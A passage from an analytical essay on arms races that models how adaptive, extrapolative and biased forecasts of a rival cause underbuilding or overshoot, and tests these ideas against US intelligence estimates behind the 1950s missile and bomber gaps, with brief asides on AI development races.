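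The same beliefs also make a race wind down too slowly. Suppose the two sides have settled at investing 50 each when they resolve part of their quarrel, which cuts a from 10 to 5. With correct foresight, both would drop to 25 at once. Adaptive sides invest 45, then 43, then 41.2, and over the whole decline each spends 200 units more than it would have with correct foresight.

Only the extrapolative sides overshoot while the race is building up. With θ = 1 they peak at 74, fall to 38.7 in year 13 and rise again to 55.3 in year 20. Their investment grows by 16 units in year 2 and 17.6 in year 3, then by 15.4, 10.5 and 4.5 in the next three years. Growth has to slow because each side adds only 0.8 units for every extra unit it expects from its rival. Extrapolators don't foresee this slowdown, even though their own replies cause it. Each side underestimates the other in the first three years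 and overestimates it from year 4, the first year in which investment exceeds 50.

At the peak in year 6, most of each side's excess investment is a correct reply to a rival that is itself investing too much. Each side expects its rival to invest 80, but the rival invests 74. A side that had judged its rival correctly would have invested 69.2, which is still 19.2 units above the balance. Its mistaken forecast that year adds the other 4.8 units.

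Whether such a race has overshot also depends on whether one counts yearly investment or total investment so far. Through year 6, the extrapolative sides have invested less in total than sides with correct foresight would have, because they started so low. Their total becomes the larger one in year 7.

You can't always tell from investment figures whether a country is slow to update its beliefs about its rival or slow to build arms. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, works out two ways to make Richardson's model respond gradually. In one, a country has adaptive expectations of its rival's arms. In the other, which economists call partial adjustment, it aims at the right level for the arms its rival held last year but can close only a fraction of the gap each year. If the two sides start from 10 and close half of the gap each year, they invest 10, 14, 17.6 and so on, the same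 figures as in the adaptive column.

### How much extrapolation does it take?

Substituting the extrapolative forecast into the investment rule, and using the fact that the two sides are identical, gives

x(t) = a + b(1 + θ)x(t−1) − bθx(t−2)

To see how a deviation from the balance develops, suppose that it is multiplied by the same number z every year. Then z has to satisfy

z² − b(1 + θ)z + bθ = 0

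and the solutions are

z = [b(1 + θ) ± √(b²(1 + θ)² − 4bθ)]/2

If the expression under the square root is positive and θ is at most 1, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the race climbs to its balance without passing it. If the expression is negative, the solutions are complex numbers, and the race swings around the balance. For θ up to 1, the race therefore goes into cycles when

b < 4θ/(1 + θ)²

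The two solutions multiply to bθ, so when they are complex each has size √(bθ), and the size of the swings is multiplied by that factor every year. The swings die out if bθ is less than 1, stay the same size if it equals 1 and grow if it is more than 1. With b = 0.8 and θ = 1, a full cycle takes about 13.6 years, and the swings in each cycle are about a fifth the size of those in the one before.

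The extrapolative race has the same equation as Paul Samuelson's 1939 model of the business cycle, which *Revisiting Samuelson's models, linear and nonlinear, stability conditions and oscillating dynamics* (Tramontana and Gardini, 2021) analyses. In Samuelson's model, people consume a share of last year's income and firms invest in proportion to the latest change in consumption. The consumption share corresponds to b and the firms' response to θ, so the conditions for cycles and stability are the same. *Economic Applications & FOD Systems*, a university tutorial on the model, adds that neither solution can be negative, so the swings always take several years rather than reversing every year.

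With b = 0.8, the race overshoots if θ is more than 0.38, and the swings grow if θ is more than 1.25. The overshoot is tiny at θ = 0.5, with a peak of 50.6, but at θ = 0.75 the peak is 58.2. A weaker reaction lowers the threshold for overshooting, to 0.17 at b = 0.5, but also makes the overshoot smaller. At θ = 1, the sides peak at 25 units if b = 0.5, which is 25 per cent above their balance of 20, and at 48 per cent above their balance if b = 0.8.

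These conditions describe identical sides that move in step, but a small difference between the sides can change the result. Suppose b = 0.8 and θ = 1, and one side invests 11 instead of 10 in year 1. The gap grows from 1 unit in year 1 to 1.6 in year 2, 3.4 in year 3 and almost 27 in year 6, and the lead switches sides every year. A gap dies out only if b(1 + 2θ) is less than 1, which at b = 0.8 means θ below 0.125.

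Real governments are unlikely to behave like this, because they don't change their whole programme every year. If each side moves only halfway to its target each year, the gap between them fades. With b = 0.8 and θ = 1, the overshoot also disappears and the race climbs smoothly to 50, so gradual adjustment can cancel the effect of a bad forecast.

Evidence on whether people extrapolate this strongly comes from a laboratory experiment with an almost identical structure, analysed in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2011). Groups of six people spent 50 rounds forecasting a price that depended on their own average forecast. They earned money for accuracy but did not know the formula for the price. In seven groups, the price rose by 20/21 for each one-unit increase in the average forecast, and in six groups it fell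 by the same amount. The correct forecast was 60 in both cases.

In groups where higher forecasts lowered the price, it soon settled at 60. In the seven groups where higher forecasts raised the price, just as a higher estimate of a rival raises investment in the worked race, it never settled at 60, and in four of them it swung widely. Participants in these seven groups usually followed trends. Of the 21 whose forecasts fitted a simple rule, 15 expected part of the latest price change to continue, with statistically significant coefficients between 0.28 and 0.97. At a slope of 20/21, the worked race would go into cycles if θ were above 0.64, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because participants also gave weight to their own previous forecasts and to the price of 60.

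### A rival that slows down

An adaptive forecaster can misjudge a rival that slows, even if it never projects a trend. If it corrects a fraction λ of its error each year, its forecast of a rival growing steadily by g units a year settles g/λ behind, where the yearly correction equals the yearly growth.

Underestimating a rival is the safer error here only while the rival keeps growing. In Liao (2025), *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information*, adaptive forecasts of a quantity that rises suddenly and then fades at a steady rate are first too low and then too high. Suppose a rival's crash programme lifts its capability 10 units above normal in year 1, and a fifth of the remaining excess disappears each year.

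| Year | Actual excess | Adaptive forecast (gain 0.5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | +1.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.8 | +1.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.9 | +1.7 |

The forecast starts too low if the gain is smaller than the share of the excess that survives each year, here 0.8, and too high if the gain is larger. In either case it ends up too high, because the forecaster still gives weight to the original surge after most of it has gone.

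A side that notices its forecasts are always too low will probably start to project its rival's growth as well as its level. This corrects the lag, but it can make the side overshoot when the rival's growth slows. Suppose a side must order weapons or data centres four years before it can use them, and its rival has been growing by 10 units a year. The side plans for a rival 40 units stronger. If the rival's growth has just dropped to 2 units a year, the rival will be only 8 units stronger, so the forecast is 32 units too high. With a reaction strength of 0.8, the side has ordered 25.6 units too many.

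The excess grows with the time over which a side has to project. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. If signals are a year old and orders take four years to fill, a side must project over five years, and the same slowdown leads it to prepare for 40 units that never come.

How long the mistake lasts depends on how quickly the side revises its belief about the rival's growth. If it corrects half of the error each year, its next four-year plan is 16 units too high, and the one after that is 8 too high. If it corrects only a fifth each year, a plan made three years into the slowdown is still about 16 units too high. Sterman (1986), in *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models*, suggests that managers whose careers began in decades of high growth may keep expecting it, in which case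 beliefs change only as fast as those managers retire.

Energy forecasters made a large error of this kind. American energy use grew rapidly until 1973 and much more slowly afterwards. According to Sterman, forecasts from as late as 1974 put consumption in 1985 at close to 130 quadrillion British thermal units, but the actual figure was below 74. Many of these forecasts came from long, detailed studies, and Sterman tested whether a simple rule that projects recent growth could stand in for those studies.

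The same rule did not exaggerate growth in every setting. Sterman also applied it to a survey that has asked American economists for inflation forecasts since 1946. The economists' forecasts were persistently too low in the 1960s and 1970s, while inflation was speeding up, and the economists were late to see turning points. Their forecasts were even lower than the rule predicted, and a version of the rule that moved each forecast a fifth of the way towards zero fitted much better. People who project trends may therefore underestimate a rival while it is accelerating, and risk overestimating it when its growth slows.

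In a race, a forecast of a rival's growth can also look more accurate than it was, because acting on it can help bring that growth about. The side that wrongly ordered 25.6 extra units gives its rival a reason to build about 20 more. If the rival does so, its growth picks up again, and anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome will find only a modest error.

### Commitments that a side cannot undo

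In the worked race, the extrapolative sides eventually correct their mistake by cutting back. If neither side could cut its yearly investment after raising it, both would stay at 74 for good. Cancelling an order may be impossible or cost almost as much as completing it, and people whose jobs or offices depend on a programme will defend it.

A side may also choose to ignore good news about its rival. Rattinger describes an extreme case where a country answers every increase in its rival's arms and no decrease, so it always responds to the highest level the rival has ever reached. If the rival goes from 80 units to 40, a country with a = 10 and b = 0.8 would cut its arms from 74 units to 42 under Richardson's rule, but stay at 74 under the one-way rule. Rattinger had in mind the complaint by Western leaders in the 1970s that the Soviet Union had kept arming while the West held back, a pattern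 Richardson's equations cannot explain. He left open whether the complaint was true.

Countries can reach high levels of arms without making such mistakes. Fearon models two countries that know each other's arms exactly, choose each year whether to build another unit, and keep everything they build. They build until neither could win a war by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs 1.5 times its victim's arms, they stop at 3 units each, because 4 against 3 is not enough. If it needs only 1.1 times, they stop at 11.

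The less a country can see of its rival's building, the higher this safe level is. With the 1.5 ratio, if a rival could add two units before anyone noticed, each country would need 5 units to be safe. So slow or patchy signals can raise the level at which a race settles even when both sides forecast correctly. Poor signals and heavy building on both sides are therefore not enough to show that a race overshot.

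### When a higher estimate lowers effort

So far a side has always invested more when it expected more of its rival. That is an assumption, and in some contests it is false. Suppose that two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. A side that puts in x against a rival that puts in y can expect

100x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of effort raises the expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². The side should keep adding effort until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit, which gives the best reply

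x = √(100y) − y

If the side believes its rival will put in 9, its best reply is 21. If it expects 25, its best reply is 25. If it expects 64, its best reply is only 16, and if it expects 100, it gives up. The best reply rises with the estimate as long as the side believes it is putting in more than its rival, and falls once it believes it is putting in less.

With correct beliefs both sides invest 25, which is the peak of the best-response curve. In a contest between equals, a side that overestimates or underestimates its rival therefore invests less than it would with correct beliefs, so an overestimate doesn't cause investment to overshoot here.

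Backward-looking beliefs can make a race overshoot if the contest is unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one side and only 25 to the other. With correct beliefs, the stronger side puts in 16 and the weaker side 4. If the stronger side overestimates its rival's effort at 16, it puts in 24, which is 50% more than it would with correct beliefs. An overestimate would push its effort below 16 only if it exceeded 64. The weaker side does less when it overestimates its rival. It drops out if it thinks the stronger side is putting in 25, but puts in 6 if it underestimates the stronger side's effort at 9.

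Both effects appear in other research on races. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a side that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and raises the risk of disaster. They also cite work in which a side that learns it is far behind gives up the prize, which lowers the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* traces the idea that laggards become discouraged to 1980s models of competition between firms. Richardson also had a variant for "submissiveness", in which a country's reaction weakens as its rival pulls ahead.

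Which shape applies depends largely on what a side loses by dropping out. A firm that abandons a patent race loses the prize but saves its money. A state that fears attack cannot drop out in the same way, so an alarming estimate is more likely to make it arm. In this respect, AI developers look more like firms in a patent race and governments more like states in an arms race, although a developer that thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may also refuse to drop out.

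Rivals may also not react to each other by any fixed rule. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a classified study of American and Soviet behaviour that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed in 1973 for RAND, a research organisation. They found that the two superpowers reacted to each other only occasionally and slowly, and in ways too varied for any general model to cover. Smith draws a similar conclusion about statistical work in general. The best evidence for a steady reaction came from India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, and that pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A value such as b = 0.8 can therefore be used to work out what would follow from a given reaction, but each real case needs its own evidence that one side reacted to the other at all.

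### Small biases in the signals

Biased signals can push a race past its balance without any projection of trends. Suppose that in the worked race every signal, and so in the end every adaptive forecast, puts the rival 5 units too high. The balance then has to satisfy

x = 10 + 0.8(x + 5)

which gives 70 instead of 50. A bias of 5 units has added 20 to each side's yearly investment, because each side replies to the other's exaggerated reply. If only one side's signals are biased, that side invests about 61 and the other about 59, although the second makes no mistake.

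A proportional bias has a larger effect. If signals overstate the rival by 10 per cent, each side behaves as though b were 0.88, and the balance rises to 83. At 25 per cent the effective b reaches 1 and no balance exists. The closer the reaction strength is to 1, the smaller the bias needed to eliminate the balance.

A side cannot detect such a bias from its forecast errors, so it usually discovers the mistake only when it gets a different kind of evidence, for instance by capturing a rival's laboratories or reading its archives. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress were a large part of why the United States developed the atomic bomb with so little caution.

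### What to look for in real races

Each of these mechanisms leaves traces that a historian could look for in budgets, estimates and minutes.

- Projected trends: the forecasters extended the rival's recent growth into the future. If they assumed that its present level would last, or moved their estimates slowly towards it, their beliefs would have held the race back while it was building up.
- Replies that rise with the estimate: higher estimates of the rival led to larger orders, and the orders would not have come anyway for domestic reasons. A side that thought it was hopelessly behind may have given up instead.
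- Slow or irreversible commitments: the side had to order years ahead, or could not cancel. Where it could adjust its plans a little each year, a bad forecast would have mattered much less.
- A rival that slows: the rival's growth fell below the projected rate, and did so for reasons that the forecasters had not allowed for. While a rival is speeding up, even people who project trends tend to underestimate it.
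- Biased signals: the evidence exaggerated the rival in a consistent direction, and the forecasters had no independent source against which to check it. This can raise a race above its proper level even if none of the forecasters projected a trend.

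## Was the missile gap a case of adaptive beliefs?

The missile gap can be checked closely for these traces because the United States has declassified the forecasts behind it and much of the forecasters' argument. The forecasters worried about the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. They set out their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of the US intelligence agencies. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) submitted each estimate, and the intelligence chiefs of the Air Force, Army, Navy and State Department could dissent in its footnotes.

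The table tracks two of their forecasts, one for mid-1961, when they thought American bombers would be most exposed, and one for mid-1963. The first two rows are counts of missiles, and the others are counts of launchers ready to fire.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | – | – | – | – |
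| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961, or 1962 at the latest | – | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (strength at that date) | – | – | – | – |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | | 91 | |

The 1961 forecasts and the actual numbers come from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate that the State Department has since published, puts the final total for the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, at four launchers at one complex. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, counts only two at the end of 1960.

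The first two rows show a different kind of estimate from the rest. Until 1960 the analysts estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union could have if it tried. That winter they forecast for the first time how many it probably would have, a change that Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained to Congress in January 1960. Part of the fall from 500 to between 140 and 200 therefore came from the change in what they were estimating.

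### The jump after Sputnik

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and a heavier one followed in November. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing note of 11 December, the forecasters then moved their estimate for the first usable Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

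An adaptive forecaster with a small gain would have changed its estimate much less, but the evidence justified a large change. The analysts believed that the satellite launchers used the same first two stages as the missile. They were also right about the technology. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reported that about 80 per cent of the ICBMs launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 had flown reliably.

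The CIA's analysts were wrong about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they wrote that it could have 100 about a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after. They acknowledged having no direct evidence that it was preparing to mass-produce them. They had "selected arbitrarily" the figure of 500 missiles on 50 launch sites to see whether the Soviet economy could support such a programme. It would have required producing about 40 missiles a month and cost between 2.2 and 3.5 billion dollars, depending mostly on how well the sites could withstand an attack. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could afford it.

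Eight months later, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* moved the first ten missiles back to 1959 and repeated in a footnote that the larger numbers were arbitrary. Fred Kaplan, in a book chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, gives a less innocent origin for the figure of 500. Air Force analysts had earlier forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, roughly the number needed to attack the United States according to American targeting studies. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, the analysts applied the same number to missiles.

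None of the backward-looking rules would have produced a missile gap if applied to the number of deployed missiles. The Soviet Union had none in 1957, 1958 or 1959, so all three rules would have forecast none for mid-1960, when there were four. For mid-1961 they would have forecast between two and eight, and there were still four. They would have missed the rise to 38 a year later. This comparison makes the rules look better than they would have been in practice, because nobody in Washington could count Soviet launchers.

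### Calculating what Moscow would want

Because the analysts had so little to project, they reasoned about Soviet aims. NIE 11-8-59 (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*), completed in February 1960, describes their judgment of Soviet goals as the critical feature of the estimate. They based that judgment partly on calculations of how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need for various purposes.

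One purpose of Soviet missiles was to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. The analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very likely damage those bases severely. But American submarines, aircraft carriers and airborne bombers could still retaliate, so the analysts did not think Soviet leaders would pay for a crash programme. They settled on an estimate of 140 to 200 missiles. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of that range matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two.

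The Air Force's intelligence chief reasoned in the same way but believed Soviet leaders had a more ambitious aim, "decisive military superiority". He forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964.

Predicting a rival's choices from its preferences and abilities resembles the rational rule more than the adaptive one, because it looks forward and draws on many kinds of evidence. Rivals in equilibrium models reason this way too. The method fails when the forecaster has the wrong model of the rival. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the inflated forecasts of the 1950s to "mirror-imaging", in which American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had preferences and abilities like their own.

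The calculation left out a good reason for the Soviet Union to wait. The SS-6 was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas missile, depended on railways and heavy ground equipment, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. CIA analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and keep working on better missiles. Tests of the SS-6 continued, and the Americans took them as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely.

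By August 1960 the analysts were warning, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that calculations of Soviet needs varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable basis for estimating Soviet goals. The CIA still forecast 150 for mid-1961, which was inside the old range.

### The tests and sites that nobody found

The estimators did respond to one kind of signal, the number of test flights. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to need 20 to 50 test flights before it could field its first missiles, and thought it could reach three or four flights a month. By August 1958 they had detected at most six flights.

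Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, saw that the forecast and the test count could not both be right. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He trusted the forecast and told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that the agency's staff must be missing tests. A committee looked for undetected tests and found none.

In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the estimators stopped describing it as a possible crash programme. In this case they were correcting a forecast in response to its error, as an adaptive forecaster does.

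They reacted much less when they failed to find any missile sites. In February 1960 an interagency group began reviewing the evidence on every suspected site. An analyst who took part recalls in the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the group reported in April that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. According to Parkinson and Potter, the group rated one of about 95 locations as confirmed, none as probable and four as possible, and was undecided about another 12. The rest were doubtful or ruled out. One of the four possible sites was Plesetsk, where the Soviet Union was in fact deploying the SS-6.

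Whether this should have changed the forecast depends on why the search found nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival has built 30 sites and a 20 per cent chance that it has built almost none, and that a search has a one in ten chance of finding any given site. If those chances are independent, the search will miss all 30 only 4 per cent of the time, so finding nothing should cut the analyst's belief in the large programme from 80 per cent to about 14. But if a single cause hides all the sites, the search will miss them all nine times in ten, and the belief should fall only to 78 per cent.

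The American estimators reasoned in the second way. The U-2 spy plane had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and Soviet security was extremely tight. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment, according to Howard Stoertz, a CIA specialist on the Soviet Union whose 1968 review of the affair is cited in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They also had reason to think production had begun. The State Department's 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* explains that they inferred this from the time since the first test, the success of the tests and the rising rate of firing.

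Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, had found a strong argument against a large Soviet missile force. They had learned from American contractors what it takes to deploy missiles, and Inlow calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had seen the sites, but not why there was no sign of so large an effort.

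The agencies drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list their August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961. The Army and Navy had cut theirs from about 140 launchers to 50, while the Air Force had raised its forecast from 185 to 200. The CIA's was 150. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". The first section's test for rational expectations was whether information available at the time could have predicted the errors. The Army's intelligence chief had the same information as the other agencies and predicted the direction of the error a year before the correction.

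### Why the forecasts came down slowly

Stoertz wrote that after 1957 the estimators had intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments". If he meant that they knew where the forecast was heading and chose to move it there in steps, they were not following the rational rule, because under that rule a forecaster who expects to lower a figure next year lowers it now.

The CIA's revisions to its forecast for mid-1961 were all downward, but that does not prove that the agency was adjusting too slowly. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has 500 missiles and an 80 per cent chance that it has none, so that the best forecast is 100. Each month in which no missiles are found should lower the forecast a little, while finding them would raise it to 500, so even a rational forecaster would usually revise downward.

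The estimators also had practical reasons to move slowly. According to Kaplan, Dulles and his staff came to doubt the early forecast in late 1958 and 1959 but had no data for a new one. Lowering the forecast was politically risky, probably more so than raising it would have been. In January 1960 Dulles faced a joint Senate hearing at which Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the yardstick for measuring the threat had changed. Parkinson and Potter write that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates.

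The estimators also could not decline to give a number. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note for Dulles, which Stoertz found years later. Kent said the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his office would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. It had to make one because the ICBM was the one threat to the United States that nothing could stop.

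### The correction of 1961

The estimators lost their best source on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk and other places. In August a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned usable photographs of far more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together, though the pictures were less sharp. Later missions covered more of the suspected sites, most of which turned out not to be missile sites or to be at an early stage of construction.

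Two other sources supported the same conclusion. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at the test range and killed many people, and American analysts gradually worked out that a replacement for the SS-6 was already in testing. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report was not enough by itself, but it weakened the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely.

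In June, the estimators cut their figure for mid-1961 to 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after satellite photographs from the summer revealed two complexes for the newer missiles, they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and would not have many more in the coming months.

The error in each forecast is the difference between the midpoint of its range and the four launchers that actually existed. The main forecast's error fell by 12 per cent between February and August 1960, by 51 per cent between August 1960 and June 1961, and by 81 per cent between June and September 1961.

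A forecaster with a fixed gain would have corrected the same share of its error each time. The rising share is closer to the best behaviour under Muth's conditions, where the gain should rise as the noise fades. The comparison is only approximate, because an adaptive forecaster corrects an error it has seen, and the estimators could not see theirs until the photographs arrived.

### Boasts, budgets and an election

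Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. By June, Proctor and Inlow had accepted this as fact in a CIA paper. They had some reason to believe him, because the estimators had noted in 1957 that Soviet announcements of this kind had generally proved true. A rival with a record of accurate claims can bluff successfully, at least for a while. Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, and Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

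The Air Force benefited from high estimates because a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one. Its forecasts were the highest in every estimate from August 1960 on. Some Strategic Air Command intelligence officers even said that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to estimate low. According to Kaplan, this was one reason few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their numbers seriously. Their estimates were nevertheless the most accurate in the table, and in June 1961 their forecast of "a few" was correct. Discounting a forecast because of its author's interests can therefore mean discarding an accurate one.

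Budget interests help explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why almost all of them were wrong at the start. The December 1957 estimate had broad support, and the CIA, which had no missile budget at stake, was still forecasting 150 launchers in August 1960. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in 2009 that the missile gap was a case of biased overestimation, in which errors lean in one direction instead of scattering around the truth. British intelligence analysts provide some support for this, because they worked from much the same raw evidence with different assumptions and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately. Their estimates of medium-range missiles were relatively poor, so they were not simply better forecasters.

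The belief became an election issue in 1960. John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, said on television that October that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Thielmann notes that the estimates Kennedy received were themselves too high, though Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to the lower ones the government gave him. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defence secretary, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had made separate estimates.

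RAND's analysts, who were outside the government, were working from an even older belief. They stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958, when the forecasts peaked. They thought they were being cautious when they studied Soviet attacks with only 150 or 250 ICBMs, and did not know that some agencies by then expected 50. Their beliefs were therefore close to the static expectation.

### Did the United States build too much?

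American investment did not follow the estimates closely. It did jump in 1957, when the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. That November, a committee appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower delivered the Gaither report, which treated SAC's bases as dangerously exposed to a surprise attack, and the press was soon discussing it. The first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and Thielmann finds that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

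Eisenhower resisted calls to do much more while the official forecasts of Soviet missiles were at their highest. He had asked an aide what had become of the earlier forecast of Soviet bombers, and learned that it had rested on false assumptions about factories. He discounted the missile forecast because he knew how the bomber forecast had failed. Critics of the adaptive rule say a sensible person should learn from past errors in this way.

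Some of the largest orders came as the forecasts were falling. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no missile gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to pay for a fleet of 29 submarines carrying Polaris missiles, and for the capacity to double production of Minuteman, a new ICBM based in underground silos. The fleet grew to 41 submarines, and the last 12 were ordered after the September estimate. In December 1962, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it".

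In his 1967 speech on how each superpower's actions trigger the other's, McNamara gave the resulting US force as 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 Polaris launchers and about 600 bombers. The part on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said 400 of them, if they reached their targets, would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

McNamara explained that planners had hedged against what the Soviet Union might build. He knew in 1961 that the Soviets had few ICBMs, but they had the factories to build many more, and he argued that security depends on preparing for "a worst plausible case". He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

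Hedging can lead a side to overbuild even when its forecast is right on average. Suppose a side wants to match its rival, having one missile too few is four times as bad as having one too many, and the rival is equally likely to end up with any number from 100 to 600. The average is 350, but the side should build 500, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of having enough. If better information narrows the range to between 100 and 200, it should build 180. If the rival then builds 150, the first plan would be 350 missiles too many and the second only 30, though neither came from a biased belief.

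On this account, the September 1961 estimate could not end the build-up because it gave the number of launchers the Soviet Union had then, while planners were worried about how many it would have in 1965. A critic in The New York Review of Books instead describes McNamara's decision as a "surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap" that wasted billions of dollars and put politics above reason. If the critic is right, the reaction strength was low, and the United States would have built many of these missiles whatever it believed about the Soviet Union.

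Both explanations fit the orders of 1961. Hedging is a less convincing explanation for later years, because forecasts of Soviet forces also came down. In October 1963, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 350 ICBM launchers in mid-1965 and 400 to 700 in mid-1969. Planners had reason to want more missiles than their rival, since they needed enough of them to survive a surprise attack. Even so, the United States had 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris launchers in 1967, more than twice the highest forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers for 1969.

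## Were other estimates of rivals also too high?

The missile gap became famous partly because it was an overestimate and partly because it came up in an election. Underestimates are seldom given names, but Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* lists several from the 1950s, along with overestimates that caused no public argument. American intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet army in the early 1950s, Soviet medium bombers from 1954 to 1957, and the growth of Soviet military spending in the middle of the decade. They overestimated submarines, fighters and, by the late 1950s, military manpower.

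American analysts underestimated Soviet military manpower while the forces grew and overestimated it after they shrank, which fits the backward-looking rules well. By the Soviet government's own figures, its armed forces doubled between 1948 and 1955 and then shrank by more than a third. When Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that they had 3,624,000 men, the current American estimate was 4,325,000, or 19 per cent higher.

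### The bomber gap

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Unlike medium bombers, these could attack the United States and fly home. At an air display in Moscow in 1955, ten Bisons, the new Soviet jet heavy bomber, flew past the stands several times in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of any fleet is out of service, they assumed there could be 40 in all. Probably only the ten existed.

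In March 1956 the analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 heavy bombers in mid-1959, made up of 400 Bisons and 300 propeller-driven Bears. Projecting the trend gives a much lower number. The analysts believed the Soviet Union had about 75 heavy bombers at the start of 1956. Even if all of them had arrived during 1955, adding 75 a year would have brought the total to only about 340 by mid-1959, less than half the forecast. The analysts explained that their evidence was incomplete and that they had also relied on judgments of how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements". They later used the same method for missiles.

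A popular account attributes the overestimate to a U-2 flight instead. Martin Knutson, who flew the U-2, recalls in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he photographed an airfield full of Bison bombers and expected a medal for proving that the gap was real. But he had photographed the entire fleet. In the popular account, analysts multiplied the number of bombers in his photographs by the number of Soviet bases, which gave them their forecast of hundreds.

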